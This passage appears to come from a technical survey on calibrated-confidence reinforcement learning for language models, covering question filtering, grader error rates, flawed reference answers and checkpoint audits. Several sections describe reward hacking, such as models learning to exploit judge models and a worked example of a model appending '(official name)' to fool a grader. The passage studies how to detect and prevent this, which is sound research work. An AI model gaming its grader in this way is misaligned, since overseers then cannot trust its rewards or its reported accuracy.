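A checkable question has a settled answer. In their theory of confidence rewards, Tan and colleagues assume that each question has a "deterministic and well-defined set of correct answers". "Why did the Roman Empire fall?" has no such set, and neither does "Who is the prime minister?" unless it specifies a country and a date.

The training set can include questions with many correct answers if a program can check each answer. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* uses 3,506 problems for reinforcement learning, and 2,318 of them have a working checker but no confirmed reference answer. A filter that required a reference answer would have removed about two-thirds of the problems.

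The answer also needs a form that a program can compare, such as a whole number or a date in a stated format. Finally, someone has to verify the reference answer, because a program that only compares the model's answer with the reference cannot detect that the reference is wrong.

### Filtering a question set

Damani and colleagues filtered Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems, after finding that grader errors could make training unstable. They kept only problems with numerical answers, for which they describe automatic checking as near-perfect. They also removed problems that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model solved more than 70% of the time. Their final training set had 15,000 problems.

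Keeping only numerical answers is simple, but it discards questions that a small change could save. A more careful filter has five steps:

1. Drop questions without a settled answer, or add the missing detail, such as a date.
2. State the unit, precision and format that the answer should have.
3. Run each stored answer through the checker as if a model had written it.
4. Test the checker on equivalent forms of the answer, which it should accept, and on near misses, which it should reject.
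5. Have someone answer the question independently and compare the result with the stored answer.

The third step takes little effort and finds real faults. *Where the Verifier Fails* cites a standard evaluation program that accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers.

The next table applies the procedure to seven questions. The film and nationality questions come from Damani and colleagues' examples, the Ohio question from the audit described earlier, and the rest are illustrations.

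| Question | Stored answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| How many different films did five friends see, given each person's total and the films they shared? | 63 | Keep |
| What is the angle? | 0.5π | Rewrite to ask for whole degrees: 90 |
| How long does the journey take? | 3 hours | Rewrite to ask for minutes: 180 |
| What nationality was the actor Jacques Sernas? | Lithuanian-born French | Rewrite to ask for his country of birth |
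| What is the largest city in Ohio? | Cleveland | Correct the answer to Columbus, then keep |
| Who is the prime minister? | A name | Add a country and a date, or drop |
| Why did the Roman Empire fall? | A paragraph | Drop |

Without a rewrite, exact match can reject an answer that many people would accept. On the Sernas question, for example, it rejects "French", which Damani and colleagues' trained model gave with a confidence of 0.4.

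Rewriting questions can introduce false positives. For example, a question about an equation with two solutions is easier to grade if it asks for their sum. But if the solutions are 2 and 3, a model that finds 1 and 4 also gives the right sum. Turning a question into multiple choice causes a similar problem. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so the model learns how often it picks the right option, not how often it could produce the answer unaided.

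### How often rules reject correct answers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule checkers on four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labelled 8,000 responses by comparing them with the stored answers. People also labelled 1,000 of these responses, and GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with theirs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93). More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct (their precision), and they accepted an average of 86% of the correct answers (their recall).

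Recall equals 1 − β, so it shows how much confidence the model would lose. The table assumes random errors and no false positives.

| Questions | Recall (%) | Confidence learned when p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics datasets, average | 86 | 0.77 |
| Skywork-OR1, a harder mathematics dataset | 78 | 0.70 |
| General science, with math-verify | 47 | 0.42 |

As in the audits described earlier, high precision does not guarantee a low false positive rate α. With 99% precision and 86% recall, α is about 0.3% if 25% of the answers are correct, but about 17% if 95% are. The labels also measured agreement with the reference answers, so a wrong answer that matched a wrong reference counted as correct.

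Huang and colleagues found that the grader's recall falls as the answering model gets stronger, probably because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare. As a model improves during training, the grader could therefore mark a larger share of its correct answers wrong, and the model could learn to state lower confidence even for answers that are just as likely to be correct as before.

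Rules are much less accurate on unfiltered questions from many subjects. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule checker had an AUROC of only 0.61 against human labels on general data. For a grader that only accepts or rejects, AUROC equals (1 + J)/2, so J was about 0.22. A model trained with this grader would score best by stating confidences only about 0.22 apart for an answer that was certainly correct and one that was certainly wrong.

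### The checker's settings

The audit of equivalent rewrites in *Where the Verifier Fails* shows how much a rule checker's strictness depends on its configuration. It covered four checkers and 4,990 stored answers. Because 2,000 of these answers were artificial, the table also gives results without them.

| Checker | Rewrites accepted (%) | Without artificial answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify, plain expressions only | 53.8 | 57.5 |
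| math-verify, default setting | 79.9 | 84.1 |
| Text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3 | 88.3 |
| String normalizer | 95.2 | 87.8 |

The first two rows use the same library, but its two settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. Leaving out the artificial answers also reverses the order of the top two checkers, so the best checker depends on the answers in the training set. These percentages are not estimates of recall in training.

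Breaking down a checker's errors by answer form helps a developer decide which questions to drop. The default math-verify setting rejected 37.5% of rewrites in set notation, but only 0.1% of answers in the original datasets used set or interval notation, so dropping those questions would remove few questions overall. For spacing and punctuation errors, the developer has to fix the checker, because a model can add a full stop to any answer.

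Restricting training to numbers does not remove every false positive either. The off-by-one errors mentioned in the first section come from the checker in the third row, which tolerates a difference of one part in 10,000, so it would accept an error of 100 when the answer is one million. Requiring exact equality fixes this for questions about whole numbers.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained models with rule checkers and with judge models, and found that the choice of grader mattered most when answers were hard to compare. It mattered less on DeepScaleR, a dataset in which many answers are numbers. But Huang and colleagues still gained 2.3 points of accuracy with that dataset by having a judge recheck the answers the rule rejected, so false negatives can affect training even when many answers are numbers.

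Huang and colleagues also found that a more accurate judge can be less useful as a reward, which is a good reason to prefer rules. They trained a small judge to recognize equivalent answers, which improved its precision and recall on fixed responses. But the model in training learned to exploit this judge, and accuracy peaked at 55.6%, compared with 57.3% with the original judge and 55.0% with the rule alone. The developer avoids this risk by keeping only questions that a rule can grade well.

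### Errors in respected question sets

Even expert-written questions can have faulty reference answers. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research institute Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that an update on 12 June had addressed errors in 42% of them.

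According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 FrontierMath problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the set. Some corrections changed the wording of a problem, so the share with a wrong stored answer may be lower. FrontierMath is also a test set and far harder than most training questions. Still, expert review before release missed many errors that a later review found.

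Other kinds of reference also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi report faults in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which marks individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. Benchmarks that use formal proof can also contain errors, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement but not that the statement matches the intended problem. An audit of five Lean benchmarks reported 4,833 possible faults and proved 398 of them mechanically.

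Suppose that 10% of stored answers are wrong, that the model cannot tell which ones, and that its answers never match the wrong ones. For an answer with a 90% chance of being correct, the confidence that scores best is then 0.81. Wrong stored answers that match the model's mistakes do more damage, as described earlier.

A quick way to look for wrong reference answers is to have a strong model answer every question and flag those where its answer differs from the reference. A person can then review the flagged questions, as in Epoch AI's update. Dropping them without review would also discard questions with correct references that the strong model got wrong. The check would still miss any wrong reference that matches the strong model's mistake.

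### Why dropping disputed questions distorts confidence

A developer might also drop every question on which several graders disagree about the model's answer. This makes the grader look more accurate without correcting any of its verdicts. In Kohli's nine-judge panel, dropping the disputed items would lower the apparent error rate from 28% to 9%, but all nine judges would agree on the errors that remained.

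Dropping disputed questions can also make the model overconfident. Suppose the model gives 100 answers, 50 of them correct, and has no way to distinguish the correct ones from the wrong ones. The graders agree on 45 of the correct answers but only 15 of the wrong ones. If every agreed verdict is right, 45 of the 60 remaining answers are marked correct. The model therefore learns to state 0.75 confidence in answers like these, although only half of them are correct.

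In general, if the filter keeps a share k₁ of correct answers and a share k₀ of wrong ones, the best confidence is

pk₁ / [pk₁ + (1 − p)k₀]

In this example, k₁ is 0.9 and k₀ is 0.3.

| True probability | Confidence learned after filtering |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 |

The filter does no harm of this kind if k₁ and k₀ are equal. That is why leaving out split votes worked well in the earlier calculation, where the judges erred equally in both directions. But if most of the disputed answers are wrong, as in the study mentioned in the previous section, dropping them raises confidence.

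Disputed questions are also often the hardest to judge. If the filter removes most of them, the model gets little practice giving intermediate confidences. A safer filter uses only features of the question, such as the type of answer it asks for, and not the model's answer. People can label a random sample of the disputed answers that remain, as in the audits described earlier.

Filtering by difficulty can instead make the model underconfident. Damani and colleagues removed easy problems by setting a maximum on the Llama model's success rate. Suppose a filter keeps half of the problems that the model in training would get right and 90% of those it would get wrong. For a group of problems that the model has a 0.8 probability of getting right, the best confidence to state during training then falls to 0.69. This happens only if the model cannot recognize which problems are easy.

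Checkable questions often come from public datasets, which adds another source of bias because the model may have memorized them. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. High confidence may be justified on a memorized problem but not on a new one that looks similar.

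### Calibration on other datasets

Damani and colleagues tested whether confidence learned on checkable questions carries over to other datasets. They trained on HotpotQA, as described in the first section, and added six other test sets. The last three columns give the expected calibration error.

| Test set | Grader in the test | Accuracy after RLCR (%) | Untrained model | Accuracy-only training | RLCR |
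|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Exact match | 62.1 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| TriviaQA | Judge model | 60.8 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| SimpleQA | Judge model | 12.1 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| CommonsenseQA | Judge model | 91.3 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| GPQA | Judge model | 41.5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | math-verify | 45.4 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K | math-verify | 86.3 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
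| Average of the last six | | 56.2 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

RLCR roughly halved the average error on new datasets, while accuracy-only training raised it slightly. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip its written analysis of what might be wrong, the average error rose only from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding that analysis to the accuracy-only model lowered its error only from 0.46 to 0.39.

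The average doesn't show that the model was overconfident on some datasets and underconfident on others. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the model was right 12% of the time, so underconfidence can account for at most 0.12 of the 0.34 error, and the rest must be overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, the model was right 91% of the time, so at least 0.21 of the 0.30 error must be underconfidence. The model may have kept its confidence too close to the levels that suited its training questions.

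The error of 0.03 on HotpotQA measures agreement with exact match, the grader that also supplied the training rewards. If exact match rejected 10% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, the model's true accuracy would be 69% instead of 62%, and the model would be underconfident by roughly 7 points. The actual false negative rate on this test is unknown, but it may be well below the 42% in Feng and colleagues' pilot, because the model was prompted to write only the answer between the tags and informed that exact match would grade it.

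The TriviaQA result is somewhat reassuring. A judge model graded the answers and probably accepted wordings that exact match would reject, yet the error was only 0.06, so the model was not much too cautious on average. But caution learned from exact match could have cancelled out overconfidence about unfamiliar facts.

Training on mathematics transferred less well to factual questions. After RLCR on the filtered Big-Math problems, the calibration error was 0.05 on held-out problems from the same set, 0.18 on HotpotQA and 0.54 on SimpleQA. Across five datasets outside mathematics, the error averaged 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the untrained model and 0.49 after accuracy-only training.

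Damani and colleagues trained one version of the mathematics model on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR. On questions outside mathematics, this version often reached the correct answer in its reasoning but then wrote an apparently random number as its final answer, probably a side effect of training only on numerical answers. Telling the model in the prompt not to do this raised its average accuracy on the non-mathematics datasets from 43.8% to 49.8%.

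*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reran RLCR on Big-Math and tested it on six datasets of factual and reasoning questions. Qwen2.5-7B's average calibration error was 0.49 before training, 0.50 after accuracy-only training and 0.20 after RLCR, so RLCR has now improved calibration on new datasets in more than one training run.

Their own method lowered the error further, to 0.16. The model also states a confidence r in its reasoning, and the reward subtracts a penalty proportional to (q − r)² when the answer is correct and to r² when it is wrong. If both penalties have weight λ, the best answer confidence is

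p / [1 + λp(1 − p)]

This is below p for any answer whose correctness is uncertain. With λ = 1, an answer that is right half the time gets a confidence of 0.40. Some of the improvement on new datasets may therefore come from lower confidence overall, which reduces calibration error wherever models tend to be overconfident.

### Open-ended answers

All of these test sets have short answers that a grader can compare with a reference answer or a multiple-choice option, so the results do not show whether the learned confidence is also accurate for essays, advice or explanations.

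It is unclear what a single confidence should mean for a long answer. Suppose an answer contains 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being correct. The expected share of correct claims is 0.95, but the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.36. Training on short answers never requires a model to distinguish between these two quantities.

One solution is for the model to state a confidence for each sentence. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method that does this and rewards each confidence according to whether the sentence is judged factually correct. This trains the model directly on long answers, but every sentence needs a verdict. Using a judge model to supply the verdicts brings back the grading errors that the developer wanted to avoid.

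A developer can find some overconfidence on uncheckable questions without a grader by asking the same question many times and adding up the average confidence for each different answer. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. Confidences of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in three incompatible answers add up to 1.5, so at least one of those confidences is too high. Damani and colleagues found that totals stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on other datasets, though by less than after accuracy-only training. The test cannot detect overconfidence in a model that always gives the same wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9, and it does not apply to open-ended questions with several good answers.

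Training only on checkable questions removes the systematic errors that judge models make on hard-to-grade answers, but not those caused by the grading rules and reference answers. It also leaves out open-ended questions, and because the training grader never sees them, auditing it cannot show whether the model's confidence is accurate on them. People have to label a sample of the model's open-ended answers to find out.

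## Combining the measures and checking the grader during training

An audit estimates a grader's error rates on one model's answers at one moment. Training changes those answers and can change the error rates, so a repair or correction that worked at the start may later fail. A developer therefore has to combine the measures from the previous sections and keep checking the grader until training ends.

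### Why one audit is not enough

Random errors occur at the same rates throughout training, but systematic errors become rarer or more common as the model learns to avoid or trigger them, as happened in the near-miss experiment.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked a judge model's mistakes during training. The model being trained answered open-ended medical and science questions, and the judge marked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. They counted the new mark as wrong if three stronger models all found the criterion unmet.

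With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new acceptances that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, that share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly accepted only about 10% of all medical criteria, which gave little warning that most of its new acceptances would later be wrong.

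An early audit can still show where a grader is weak. Before training on the programming tasks described earlier, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. This count predicted which tasks would produce rewarded false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The share of false positives did not grow even when training ran for twice as long. The audit worked because the model kept making the same mistakes during training, but the audit could not have found a trick that the model learned only later.

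It is unclear how often error rates change in ordinary training with reference answers. Gupta and Joshi call such a change a hypothesis because the main evidence compares different models instead of following one model through training.

### What to check at each checkpoint

At each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved, for example, every 100 steps), the developer should test the model on a hidden set of questions that are never used to compute the reward and whose answers people have verified. The training grader also grades the model's answers to these questions, so the developer can compare the share the grader accepts with the share that is correct. Chenyu Zhou used this comparison and saw acceptance reach 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%.

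False positives and false negatives can cancel each other out, so a gap of zero between the two shares does not mean the grader is reliable. The developer should track the gap over time and calculate it separately for each slice.

Between rounds of human labelling, a stronger judge can help detect changes in the training judge's error. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading every answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family every 20 steps. A constant bias in either judge shifts the difference between their scores by a constant amount, so only a growing difference counts as evidence that the model is exploiting the training judge. In confidence training, however, a constant bias also does harm because the model learns to include it in its stated confidence. Measuring that bias requires human labels.

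The developer can also use those labels to compare stated confidence with accuracy in each slice. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) show why an overall average is not enough. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, rewarding each answer with a judge's estimate of the probability that it was correct. They also checked every answer against the reference but did not use the result in the reward. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the model's accuracy, so the judge was slightly too cautious on average.

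In a separate run on problems that the untrained model mostly failed, the same judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, although only 17% were. A model whose confidence reward used these probabilities as labels would learn to state an average confidence of about 0.28 on such problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor, whose company built the judge, suggest recalibrating it with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

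Finally, people should label fresh samples of the accepted answers in which the model is most confident. Exploitable errors are most common among these answers, because the reward favours full confidence in any answer that the grader always accepts. False positives also distort the reward most when confidence is high. Under RLCR, a false positive adds twice the stated confidence to the reward, which is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.4 at 0.2.

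### Using a trusted grader for some steps

A developer who can use a more reliable grader for only part of the training could alternate it with the less reliable one. Egashira and colleagues tested this in their arithmetic experiments, with an exact calculation as the trusted grader. Where the model would otherwise have plateaued, using the trusted grader once every 10 steps let it largely recover, though it learned more slowly. In the run that collapsed, using the trusted grader once every 10 steps slowed the collapse only slightly, but using it every other step prevented the collapse.

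In most cases, the model kept the habit that the faulty grader rewarded and also did the arithmetic correctly. The faulty grader then accepted every answer. An accuracy-only model learns nothing when every answer gets the same reward, so it effectively learned only from the trusted steps.

A confidence reward would not ignore the faulty steps in this way. When every answer is accepted, a response that states a higher confidence still earns more. If the trusted grader supplies a share t of the verdicts and the faulty one accepts everything, the best confidence is

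1 − t(1 − p)

| Trusted grader | Confidence when p = 0.8 | When p = 0.5 | When p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 steps | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Every 2 steps | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Every step | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Alternation that restores accuracy can therefore leave the model badly overconfident. One possible remedy is to base the reward on acceptance alone during the faulty steps and apply the Brier penalty only during the trusted steps. The best confidence would then be p, although the faulty steps would still influence the answers. None of the studies cited here has tested this.

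Trusted verdicts can go to selected questions instead of whole steps. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026, *When Self-Belief Misleads*) added correct labels for 20% of the problems to training on majority answers. These labels helped most on questions where they would change the model's update most. Calculating that change requires the correct answer, so their practical method trains small classifiers to predict the change from signals such as how the votes are divided and response length.

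Developers can also retrain the judge. Gupta and Joshi report that retraining a judge on its discovered false positives sharply reduced them but did not stop new ones. Any retraining also makes the audited error rates out of date.

### A worked example

All numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 50,000 questions with stored answers and can pay for 1,000 human labels. The answer is a whole number for 16,000 questions, a name for 14,000, a quantity with a unit for 10,000 and an explanation for 10,000. The grader compares text, and a small judge model rechecks any names that the text comparison rejects. The calculations assume that the model can tell the four types apart and that errors within each type are random.

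The developer drops questions whose answers are explanations, because a program cannot reliably compare explanations. This leaves 40,000 questions. If the dropped questions had stayed in training, and the grader had rejected 70% of correct explanations and accepted no wrong ones, the model would have learned to state a confidence of 0.24 for an explanation with a 0.8 probability of being correct.

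For the audit, the untrained model answers each remaining question once. People then label 75 accepted and 75 rejected answers of each type, using 450 of the 600 labels set aside for this step.

| Type | Accepted (%) | Wrong among 75 accepted | Correct among 75 rejected | α (%) | β (%) | Confidence when p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 70 | 1 | 6 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.78 |
| Names | 60 | 3 | 15 | 7.0 | 12.2 | 0.72 |
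| Quantities | 40 | 3 | 36 | 4.9 | 42.9 | 0.47 |

The grader does worst on answers that are quantities. Of the 36 correct answers it rejected, 30 use a different unit from the stored answer, such as 2,000 metres instead of 2 kilometres.

The developer repairs the grader by adding unit conversion, and it now accepts 64% of quantities. The labels that prompted the repair would overstate how well it works, so people use the other 150 audit labels on new quantity answers. They find 3 wrong answers among 75 accepted ones and 12 correct answers among 75 rejected ones. These counts give an α of 7.8% and a β of 8.6%, and the learned confidence for p = 0.8 rises from 0.47 to 0.75. If the repair had failed, the developer could have dropped the quantities and trained on 30,000 questions, but the model would then have had no feedback on its confidence in quantities.

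The developer trains the model with the remaining grader errors in place, then corrects its confidences with (q − α)/J, using the grader's error rates for each answer type. The corrected confidence is 0.80 for all three types. Pooled rates would have given 0.83 for whole numbers, 0.76 for names and 0.80 for quantities. These results depend on a small audit, and for names, uncertainty about how many rejected answers are correct could put the corrected confidence anywhere from 0.75 to 0.84.

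**Checking during training.** The developer keeps the 600 audited questions out of training and uses them as the hidden set. Because the audit sampled by the grader's verdict, the developer weights the results to correct for this. The annotators have already established the correct answers to these questions, so most later answers match one they have labelled. At each of four checkpoints, the annotators label 50 hidden-set answers with unfamiliar wording and 50 training answers that the grader accepted, choosing the most confident of each type.

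| Step | Accepted share minus accuracy (points) | The same for names | Wrong among 50 confident accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3 | −6 | 1 |
| 200 | −4 | −6 | 1 |
| 300 | +1 | +6 | 7 |

After step 200, the model starts adding "(official name)" to its answers, and the small judge accepts half of all wrong names instead of 7%. The problem is visible in the gap for names and in the seven wrong answers, but not in the overall gap, which is closer to zero than before and would look like an improvement on its own. With the old error rates, the conversion now gives 0.91 for a name with p = 0.8 and 0.63 for one with p = 0.2.

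The developer changes the grader to ignore text in brackets, returns to the model from step 200 and resumes training. The developer uses the last 100 labels on the checkpoint at step 400, where the gap for names is back to −6 points. The final conversion uses error rates estimated from that checkpoint's answers to the hidden set.

| Stage | Whole numbers | Names | Quantities | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
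| No measures | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| After filtering and the audit | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.47 | Not trained |
| After the unit repair | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 | Not trained |
| After conversion | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Not trained |
| At step 300, with the old conversion | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.80 | Not trained |
| After the second repair and new rates | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Not trained |

The audit changes no confidence by itself, but the repair and the conversion both depend on it.

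### Measures that support or hinder each other

Repairs should come before corrections because the unit errors were systematic, and removing them left errors that a single pair of rates per type could describe. The hidden set and the labels on confident accepted answers also complement each other, as random and targeted samples do in an audit.

Filtering makes auditing harder because it leaves fewer errors to find. If one accepted answer in 200 is wrong, a random sample of 75 accepted answers has a 69% chance of containing no errors. The developer then needs a larger audit to estimate α, even though the grader is better.

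Requiring every judge on a panel to accept an answer makes the corrected reward noisier. In the earlier example of three independent judges, this rule raised the false negative rate to 49%. Correcting the reward would remove the resulting underconfidence, but for an answer with p = 0.8, it would take about 6 times as many verdicts as with an error-free grader to measure the expected reward equally precisely. With a majority vote, it would take about twice as many as with an error-free grader.

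Advice from accuracy-only training may not carry over either. Gupta and Joshi note that some studies tell developers to avoid false positives first, while others tell them to maximize J. Without correction, random errors shift the learned confidence by

α(1 − p) − βp

At p = 0.8, each point of β therefore moves the confidence four times as far as a point of α. When the model is usually right, a grader that rarely accepts wrong answers can distort confidence more than a more lenient one. The lenient grader can do more damage when the model is usually wrong. False positives that the model can exploit remain dangerous in both cases.

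The hidden set also becomes less reliable with use. If a developer repeatedly adjusts the grader to improve results on the same questions, the grader will score better on them than on new ones. Replacing some of the questions at each checkpoint limits this problem but requires more labels.

### When to stop a run

A rising training reward is not a good reason to continue training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weaker judge, the training reward was at or near its highest at the end, but the model's score on HealthBench, which was not used in training, had peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score was still rising at the last checkpoint.

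They also tested a warning sign that needs no grader. They had the model write answers with the criteria in view, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the criteria were hidden. This difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked. Short factual questions have no criteria to hide, so a developer would need the hidden set instead.

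The checks above suggest pausing a run when any of these happens:

- The accepted share of hidden-set answers rises at two checkpoints in a row while accuracy does not.
- The gap between accepted share and accuracy moves by more than its margin of error in any slice, even if it moves towards zero.
- Wrong answers become more common among confident accepted answers.
- The grader accepts nearly every response, although accuracy on the hidden set is much lower.
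- Confidence matches the grader's verdicts more closely but human labels less closely.

No study cited here has tested these conditions in confidence training. With three slices, four checkpoints and independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46%. The developer should therefore respond to the first alarm by collecting more labels in the affected slice, and end the run if those labels confirm the problem.

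After a confirmed problem, returning to an earlier checkpoint is safer than continuing from the current one with a better grader. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated retraining of reward models, which learn from human preferences to score answers. Exploitation of the reward model tended to decrease with each round, though the gains in performance shrank. Restarting from the original language model was reliable, while models that started from later versions often failed to recover from early exploitation.

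### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a list of items that studies should report so that others can judge their graders' errors.

| Subject | Items to report |
|---|---|
| Grader | Identity, version, answer-extraction settings and coverage; what unit it judges and its output limit; the grader used for evaluation, listed separately |
| Grader error | False positive and false negative rates, or J with an interval, on the model's own answers at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or systematic; attempts to fool model-based graders; share of invalid verdicts |
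| Training | A trusted measure of accuracy beside the training reward; final and best checkpoints; success with one attempt and with several; variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs that reward random answers or correct formatting; tests newer than the model and a check for memorized questions; results by problem and category |
| Training without reference answers | Share of rewards that were correct, as well as share of labels |
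| Data | Checks of the reference answers; removal of examples that earned rewards by exploiting a grader; published verdicts and code |

They also advise against relying on entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, as a sign that training is healthy.

The list covers accuracy but not stated confidence. A study of confidence training should also report calibration against human labels in each slice, alongside calibration against the training grader. If the developer converted the confidences, readers need the original values and the error rates used so they can redo the conversion when a better audit becomes available.
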